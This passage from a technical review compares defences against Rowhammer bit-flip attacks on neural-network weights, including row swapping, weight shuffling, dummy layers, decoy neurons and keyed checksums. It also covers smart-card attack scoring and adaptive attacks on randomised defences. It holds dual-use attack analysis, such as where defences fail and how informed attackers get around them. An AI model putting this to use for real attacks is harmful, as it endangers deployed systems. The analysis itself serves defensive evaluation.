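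Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection to both versions in *DNN-Defender*. They argue that row swapping works well only against an attacker who doesn't know how the memory is organised. An attacker who does know could keep track of the row they want to damage and hammer whichever row is next to it at the time. This objection seems to assume that the attacker knows more than the mechanism. After a swap, they would also need to know which data the controller has moved next to the target, which depends on the random draw.

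DNN-Defender therefore moves the row under attack instead of the one the attacker is accessing. The owner of a neural network marks the rows that hold its most important weights, and the memory regularly swaps each of them with a random row. Copying a row restores its charge, so the attacker has to start again. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can see where the row has gone and follow it. The defence works by moving the row before the attacker can complete the 4,800 accesses assumed necessary to flip a bit, so it would still work if the new position were public.

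In tests of the scheme, a CIFAR-10 network kept 91.71% accuracy under a bit-flip attack that reduced accuracy to 10.9% without the defence. But the scheme relies on the owner marking the right rows, because it gives the others less protection.

### Moving the weights

Software can make the attacker miss without any change to the memory. HammerDodger rearranges a network's channels, the groups of weights that each produce one of a layer's outputs. The order of the channels doesn't matter as long as the next layer uses the same order. If two channels produce 3 and 5, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 4, the sum is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. Swapping the channels together with their multipliers gives the same sum. A layer with 64 channels can therefore be in any of about 10<sup>89</sup> orders without changing the network's answers.

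Gongye and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the weights, the layout of the memory chip and how addresses map to it. To decide how often to shuffle, they also suppose that the attacker can find the moved bits immediately after each shuffle. The attacker would still need dozens of seconds to prepare the memory and flip a bit, so they recommend shuffling every second. If this argument is right, the order of the channels doesn't need to stay secret for more than a moment. They did not test the argument against an attacker who follows the shuffles.

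The HammerDodger experiments used an attacker who chooses bits for the original order and hits whatever the shuffle has put there. They covered 20 sets of flips for each of three networks and 4,000 random orders. Average accuracy stayed high, but in some orders the flips landed on important bits and did serious damage. HammerDodger therefore has a second component, which regularly runs one of 20 stored pictures through the network and compares the outputs with those of the undamaged network. If the outputs differ too much on average, it reloads the weights from disk. With a strict limit on this difference, all three networks kept nearly their full accuracy.

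Shuffling a ResNet18 network took only 14 milliseconds, and with the monitor running, the network processed 85.1 pictures a second instead of 86.3. Reloading took 210 milliseconds, so frequent damage would slow the network more noticeably.

ObfusBFA, the defence by Yan and colleagues, moves weights by inserting layers that pass their input on unchanged and neurons whose weights are all zero. In program code, it inserts instructions that do nothing. These additions closely resemble the dummy rounds of a cipher chip, except that they change where an operation's data or instructions are rather than when the operation happens.

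The program looks for the most sensitive weights, inserts a random number of dummies before them, and searches again. It accepts the new layout only if no sensitive weight is at an address that held one before. An attacker who aims at the old addresses should hit only unimportant bits. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the original network and every detail of the method, but not the random numbers or the altered network. They compare this to Kerckhoffs's principle.

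Unlike Gongye and colleagues, they tested an attacker who knows the method. The attacker can't tell how far each weight has moved, so he or she flips a range of positions around every old address, up to 11 places in each direction. The defence kept the success rate of targeted attacks below 9% in 14 of the 15 combinations of attack and network. The exception was the T-BFA attack on ResNet34, which succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the attacker who ignored the defence. In the untargeted tests, accuracy fell by at most about nine percentage points.

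This was an easy test for the defence. A dummy layer for 64 channels contains 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, so it can shift every weight stored after it by thousands of places, far beyond a range of 11. In many of the tests, widening the range from 3 to 11 changed nothing, which suggests that the attacker was searching in the wrong place throughout. The results show that this way of guessing fails, but they are weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker with a better way to find the weights.

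Yan and colleagues consider an attacker who reconstructs the altered network, and answer that the owner can keep changing the layout. They suggest a new layout every ten minutes because Rowhammer may take hours. But elsewhere in the paper they write that flipping the bits takes dozens of seconds, and the attack by Abumandour and colleagues took 24 to 32 seconds once they had prepared the memory. Ten minutes would leave time for several such attacks if the attacker could learn the layout quickly. The owner could change the layout more often, since creating a new one takes seconds at most, but Yan and colleagues report no test of whether the owner could do so before an attacker learned the layout and flipped the bits.

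For a ResNet32 network on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues list TA-LBF as succeeding 1.9% of the time against ObfusBFA and 6.3% against Aegis. This comparison needs care because the Aegis figure comes from an attacker who ignored its exits. The adaptive version of the same attack succeeded 60.8% of the time against Aegis, and ObfusBFA has not been tested against an equally well-informed search.

### Decoys among the neurons

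A progressive bit search targets the weights with the largest gradients. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, exploit this by giving a few "honey neurons" unusually sensitive weights and watching only those. The name comes from the honeypots that computer security staff set up to attract intruders.

One way to make a decoy is to multiply a neuron's output *o* by a factor γ and divide the weights *w* that receive it by the same factor. In normal use the two changes cancel. If a bit flip then adds an error *e* to such a weight, the next layer receives

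*(w/γ + e) · γo = wo + γ · e · o*

A bit flip in a decoy has γ times its usual effect. Liu and colleagues generally set γ to 2, which doubles the damage and makes the attacker's search likely to choose the decoy. The defence compares the sum of the decoy weights with a stored value and restores any damaged weights from a clean copy in protected memory. In most of the networks tested, fewer than 1% of the neurons were decoys.

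The defence relies on a stored secret, the number and positions of the decoys. Liu and colleagues tested what happens as the attacker learns more. An "expert" knows how the defence chooses and builds decoys but not where they are, while an "oracle" knows everything. The table gives averages over six networks. A repair counts as successful if it brings accuracy to within three percentage points of the original.

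| Attacker | How the attacker uses the knowledge | Attacks detected | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing of the defence | Ordinary Rowhammer-based search | 100% | 85% |
| Expert | Avoids the weights with the largest gradients | 100% | 76% |
| Expert | Avoids the most active neurons | 100% | 75% |
| Expert | Attacks only the most active neurons | 100% | 82% |
| Expert | Avoids neurons that attracted flips in 50 trial searches | 100% | 81% |
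| Oracle | Avoids every decoy | None | None |

The defence performed only moderately worse against attackers who knew the mechanism. The worst result was for ResNet-34, where the share of successful repairs fell to 64%. Detection is easier than repair because a single flip in a decoy reveals the attack, and the experts never avoided every decoy.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle's knowledge completely defeats the basic defence. They call this attacker often impractical, but their threat model already gives every attacker the full structure and weights of the altered network, including the decoys. The secret is safe only while the decoys are hard to recognise, so it is less secure than a random number the attacker has never had access to. If the secret leaks, the owner can build a new set of decoys.

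The defence against the oracle relies much less on secrecy. It turns every neuron in the most sensitive layers into a decoy. In moderately sensitive layers, it makes decoys of the most active neurons and reduces the sensitivity of the next most active ones. An attacker who avoids both kinds is left with weights that do little damage. For ResNet-20, the number of flips needed rose from 14 to 243, with decoy weights making up 2.4% of the total. Because this attacker knew where everything was, the result is better evidence of lasting protection than any of the perfect detection rates.

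### A checksum with a secret key

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) checks all the 8-bit weights by dividing each layer's weights into groups, adding up each group and storing just two bits of the sum on the processor chip. The network recalculates these bits whenever it loads the weights. If they don't match the stored bits, it sets the whole group to zero. Most weights are close to zero anyway, so this does much less harm than leaving the damaged weight in place.

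The two bits are enough because the progressive bit search nearly always flips a weight's highest bit, which changes the weight by 128. For a sum *M*, the bits are

*⌊M/128⌋ mod 2* and *⌊M/256⌋ mod 2*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A change of 128 always alters the left-hand bit. Two changes in the same direction add up to 256 and alter the other one. But if one flip adds 128 and another subtracts 128, the sum stays the same and the check misses both.

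An attacker who knew the groups could choose such pairs deliberately. RADAR therefore forms each group from weights that are far apart in memory and uses a secret 16-bit key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract. The same pair of flips may now change the sum by 256 instead of zero. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about the checksum but not the key or the spacing of the groups. Both are stored secrets and can differ from layer to layer.

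A 16-bit key has only 65,536 possible values, which would be far too few for a cipher. But unlike a codebreaker, the attacker here can't test guesses at the key in advance, because the stored bits are on the processor chip and the threat model rules out reading them there.

In 100 attacks of ten flips each on ResNet-18, the check detected about 9.6 flips per attack on average. Setting the affected groups to zero raised ImageNet accuracy from 0.18% to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and to 60.7% with groups of 512, compared with 69.8% for the undamaged network. Those attacks used the ordinary search, which is not designed to create cancelling pairs. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who avoids the highest bits and flips the next-highest ones instead would need more flips to do the same damage.

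### When almost any flip will do

HammerDodger and ObfusBFA are both based on the observation that random flips barely affect a network. Gongye and colleagues confirmed this for 8-bit weights. Yan and colleagues found something similar in program code, where reversing one of 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematics library was harmless in 99.8% of cases. If a defence can turn every aimed flip into a random one, the attack should fail.

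Abumandour and colleagues object that this holds only for flips spread over the whole network. CoarseHammer works with a flip almost anywhere in the few high-precision numbers, so it doesn't need the exact positions that HammerDodger and ObfusBFA change. NeuroPots can't lure CoarseHammer, which doesn't use gradients, and RADAR checks only the 8-bit weights. Abumandour and colleagues did not test this objection. The only network defences they ran CoarseHammer against were Aegis and Ranger, which limits the size of each layer's output.

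They did calculate how much an attacker gains by not needing exact bits. Suppose the attacker has examined *m* pages of memory for weak cells, any given cell can flip with probability *q*, and each page of the network's data that interests the attacker contains *b* useful bits on average. The chance of being able to flip at least one useful bit is

*1 − (1 − q)<sup>mb</sup>*

An attacker who needs *r* exact bits, each on a different page, succeeds with a probability of about

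*(mq/r)<sup>r</sup>*

In very sturdy memory, with one weak cell in 100 million, and with one gigabyte of pages examined, the chance of hitting any useful bit was at least 94.8% for all six image and audio networks. The chance of hitting one exact bit was 0.26%, and the chance of hitting 28 exact bits was about 2 in 10<sup>113</sup>. A secret layout works by making exact positions hard to hit, but CoarseHammer doesn't need to hit exact positions.

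The experiment on a real machine provides some support for this, because operating systems already randomise where a program's data go, and the attack still worked. In 40 trial loads of ResNet18, the pages with the targeted numbers appeared at 79 different positions in the order in which the system handed out memory. The attacker never learned which page had ended up where, but hammered all the prepared places and reduced the network's accuracy to that of guessing. However, this kind of random placement was not designed to protect neural networks.

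The objection seems strongest against HammerDodger's shuffling. Reordering the channels moves the high-precision numbers around within their own block, but a flip anywhere in that block can do the damage, and moving a damaged number within the block doesn't repair it. The objection is less certain against ObfusBFA, which randomly changes the layer shapes that CoarseHammer uses to find its targets. The dummies might make the targets harder to find, even though they don't make them more resistant to flips.

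HammerDodger's monitor could also matter more than its shuffling. CoarseHammer ruins accuracy for every kind of picture, which is the change the monitor is designed to detect. Reloading the weights would undo the damage, but the attacker could then flip the bits again, and the network might spend much of its time reloading. Abumandour and colleagues discuss only the shuffling, and nobody has reported testing CoarseHammer against HammerDodger.

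## How should a randomised defence be tested against someone who knows it?

Most defences that attackers later broke had passed their designers' own tests. Smart-card certification laboratories and machine-learning researchers have long experience of this problem. The laboratories attack chips with access to the design documents, and the researchers have repeatedly had to retest networks whose randomness had defeated earlier attacks.

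### What a secret design is worth in a smart-card rating

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and the EU's certification scheme builds on it. For smart cards, evaluators add up points for the effort an attack takes. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the points in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which closely follows the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). ENISA's current version applies to certifications begun since 29 December 2025, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025).

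Evaluators score the time, expertise, design knowledge, number of chips and equipment that an attack needs. They score identification (working out the attack and showing that it works) and exploitation (repeating it on another chip from a written script) separately, then add the two scores. The total gives the level of attacker the chip can resist. Up to 15 points earns no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, presented the same scale in May.

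These are the points for design knowledge:

| Level | Who has the information | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted | The developer, and others who sign a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitive | Particular teams at the developer | 4 | 3 |
| Critical | Teams with a strict need to know, behind stronger physical protection | 6 | 5 |
| Critical+ | A few individuals | 9 | Rated High |
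| Not practical | Nobody outside highly secured IT systems | Rated High | Rated High |

The exploitation points rarely matter, because ENISA assumes that the first attacker puts everything the second needs into the script. The guide calls this a worst case, because rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

Suppose an evaluator finds a laser attack on a chip whose design is public. This example is hypothetical, but it uses the official points.

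| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Design knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

The sum is 22, which is Enhanced-Basic. With the same circuit and laser, the total would be 24, still Enhanced-Basic, if the attacker needed restricted information to work out the attack. It would be 26 for sensitive information and 28 for critical information, both Moderate, and 31 for Critical+ information, which is High.

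But the attacker may not need the documents. They might be able to reverse-engineer the chip instead, with a second kind of expert (7 points instead of 5) and a purpose-built workstation (5 instead of 3). If the time stayed in the same bracket, that route would score 26. The lowest-scoring route determines the rating, so locking the documents away would add four points instead of nine.

There is a good case that these points only measure effort. Stealing well-guarded documents is hard, and a developer can't earn the points just by calling a design secret. For sensitive and critical information, an audit of the developer's sites has to confirm the protection. The developer also shares the information with the laboratory testing the chip, so secrecy doesn't hide a weakness from the testers. In its section on software attacks, ENISA rules out "security by obscurity" as a valid defence.

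But the scale adds secrecy and technical resistance together, so the final level doesn't show how much each contributed. In the example, the High rating would fall to Enhanced-Basic if the design leaked, even though the chip hadn't changed. The European Commission provides for reassessing an unchanged product when the threats to it change, which presumably covers a leak. An evaluator could make the rating follow Kerckhoffs's principle by setting the points for design knowledge to zero.

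The same scale can be used to score random timing. In the experiments by Dobraunig and colleagues, recovering four key bytes took about 7.5 minutes of glitching against 22 dummy rounds and 38 minutes against 66. If each of the other three groups of four bytes took as long, recovering the whole key would take half an hour against 22 dummy rounds and about two and a half hours against 66. For exploitation, an attack of less than an hour scores 0 and one of less than a day scores 3, so tripling the dummy rounds would add 3 points. That is more than the 2 points a non-disclosure agreement adds for identification, but less than the 4 points added by restricting the design to particular teams.

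Repeated attempts also count towards the rating if each failure can destroy a chip. An attack that needs more than 100 chips gets three points for identification and six for exploitation. Above a limit of at most 500 chips, exploitation counts as impractical and the rating is High. A chip that reliably shuts itself down after detecting a fault can therefore score far better than one that lets the attacker keep trying.

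### Averaging over the random choices

Machine-learning researchers faced this problem with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool an undamaged network. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the network's gradient, so some defences transformed every picture at random before classifying it. This changed the gradient from one step of the attack to the next, and the attacks of the time failed.

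Attackers responded by averaging. If *x* is the picture, *δ* the alteration and *r* the random values for one run, the attacker looks for a *δ* that makes

*average over r of error(x + δ, r)*

as large as possible. Such an alteration can work against most draws without the attacker predicting any of them. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, recall that attackers overcame one defence of this kind by including its own random transformations in the attack.

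In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many defences had only made gradients hard to use, sometimes through randomness. They broke most of the defences proposed at the time by working around this, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022).

Designers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but often chose the wrong ones. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from three leading conferences by tailoring an attack to each, although most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude from this that evaluators shouldn't just reuse an attack that beat an earlier defence.

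Analysing a defence only against the strongest known attacks on an unprotected cipher can miss the attack that breaks it. Gierlichs and colleagues analysed the 2012 cipher scheme this way. The attack that broke the scheme needed 36 faults, so it would have been a poor choice against a chip with no defence.

### When the average is the wrong target

Averaging can also make a defence look better than it is. A randomised ensemble trains several networks and picks one at random for each input. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported that such ensembles correctly classified about 15 percentage points more of the attacked pictures than a single network trained to resist attacks. Their attacker knew all the networks and used the exact average over them. They also argued on theoretical grounds that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one.

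Dbouk and Shanbhag found that this attack was weaker than it looked. Suppose an ensemble has two classifiers and uses each half the time. The first gives a wrong answer if the input moves more than 0.8 units to the right, and the second if it moves more than 0.8 units up. The attacker may move the input at most one unit in total.

- Following the average takes the input diagonally, about 0.71 units right and 0.71 up, which fools neither classifier.
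- Moving it one unit right fools the first classifier, so the attack works half the time.

The averaging attack targets a combined classifier that the ensemble never uses. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for ensembles of simple linear classifiers, this attack can find nothing even when a successful alteration exists. Their own attack goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't make the ensemble more accurate on average. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against two-network ensembles in five architectures. In all five, the ensembles lost their advantage over the single network and did worse than it.

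*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) refined the attack by going through the classifiers in random order, so that it would not favour any of them.

This is another reason for caution about the adaptive tests of Aegis, which also added up the errors at all exits. The proof doesn't cover those tests, because it concerns altered inputs and linear classifiers, while a bit-flip attacker alters the network. But a misleading total could help explain why adaptive TA-LBF sometimes did worse than the original attack.

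### Attackers who try again

Lucas and colleagues examined an attacker who submits the same altered picture repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. A randomised defence draws new random values each time, so every attempt gives the attacker another chance. They call this weakness the "Nag Factor" and measured it by comparing randomised defences with fixed versions, which reuse the same random values and so always give the same picture the same answer.

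Lucas and colleagues confirmed the effect on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on the label. The randomised version did worse than the fixed one against repeated attempts at every setting they tried, including the 100 copies used by the defence's designers. More copies make the vote steadier and so reduce the effect.

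The fixed versions might be easier to attack for someone who knows their values. Lucas and colleagues therefore attacked the fixed and randomised versions of three defences with full knowledge of how they worked. For randomised smoothing, the two versions performed equally well with about five or more copies. For a defence that adds noise and then cleans the picture with an energy-based model, they performed nearly identically.

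The exception was DiffPure, which cleans the picture with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. With one fixed noise pattern, it classified 67% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and alternating among three did as well as fresh noise.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, but a loss of 21 percentage points is too large to dismiss. The result for three patterns is more revealing, because an attacker who knew all three could take them into account. Part of the 88% may therefore only reflect the attack's weakness against changing noise.

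They advise designers to avoid randomness where possible, but this doesn't carry over easily to bit flips. Wang and colleagues found that random exits did better than fixed ones against adaptive attackers in every comparison. One likely reason is that a single altered picture passes through every part of the network, while an attacker who damages separate classifiers has to use flips on each. Aegis could still be vulnerable to repeated attempts.

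Certification laboratories also test less protected versions of a product. ENISA allows developers to supply "open samples", chips on which the evaluator can run any test program and sometimes bypass countermeasures. The evaluator can then look for weak spots without the chip shutting down, and use the findings to help decide where to attack the real product.

An ordinary attacker can't buy such a chip, so the evaluator calculates two scores. One covers the tests as performed and adds as many as nine points for access to the sample. The other estimates the effort an attack would take without the sample. Normally the lower score counts. A similar comparison would help with any randomised defence, because it would show how much protection is lost when the random values stop changing.

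### The random source as a target

All these tests assume the random numbers are sound. Gierlichs and colleagues did allow for an attacker who suppresses all the random dummy rounds, and a later attack on the repaired scheme corrupted the random string itself. Wang and colleagues instead assume that Aegis has perfect random numbers, which makes the exits easier to study but leaves the generator untested.

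ENISA's catalogue of known attacks includes changes in voltage, temperature or light that can make a hardware generator's output predictable or even constant.

Evaluators must consider these attacks, and ENISA expects designs to include tests of the generator. Such tests can't catch everything. For example, a chip can't detect from its own output that another chip produces the same sequence. Some open samples therefore give the laboratory direct access to the generator's raw output, where a loss of randomness is easier to see.

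The harm from a weak random generator depends on what the defence uses it for. If the bits that schedule dummy rounds become predictable, the attacker can time faults more easily, but an infective scheme may still scramble the faulty result. If a random mask becomes predictable, the scrambling fails. In Aegis, a generator that picked some candidates more often than others would bring back the popular exits that the random draw is meant to avoid.

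Exits can be used unevenly even when the draw is fair, as Saragih and colleagues found with simple images. A test of Aegis should therefore measure how often each exit is used on real inputs, as well as check that the generator works.

### Which tests exist

Who does the testing also matters, and in certification it is a laboratory separate from the developer. ENISA expects tests of a new chip to take about three person-months, and if the developer disputes the score, the certification body decides. Academic defences have no such process, so their independent testing depends on outsiders choosing to attack them.

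The table shows which tests researchers have published for the infective AES schemes and Aegis. "Partly" means a test covers only some of the relevant attacks or designs.

| Test | Infective AES schemes | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the design | **Yes.** Attackers worked from the published algorithms | **Partly.** The designers' attacks covered all exits, but ignored the confidence threshold and the number of candidates |
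| Averaging over randomness | **Yes.** Attackers combined results from many runs with fresh random values | **Partly.** The attacks added up the errors at all exits, regardless of how often the network used each one |
| Shared components | **Partly.** Simulated attacks changed the round counter and the random string, but the known tests with a damaged AES table covered other duplicated designs | **Partly.** The designers tried a targeted attack on early layers, and outsiders simulated an untargeted one on shared parameters |
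| Repeated attempts | **Yes.** Researchers counted the faulty encryptions needed to recover the key | **None known** that gives success rates for individual pictures |
| Biased randomness | **Partly.** The 2012 designers considered suppressed dummy rounds, and a later simulation corrupted the random string | **None known.** The designers assumed perfect random numbers |
| Independent testers | **Yes.** Several teams broke or re-examined the schemes | **Partly.** Outsiders tested a targeted attack that ignored the exits and an untargeted attack, but no targeted attack designed around the exits |
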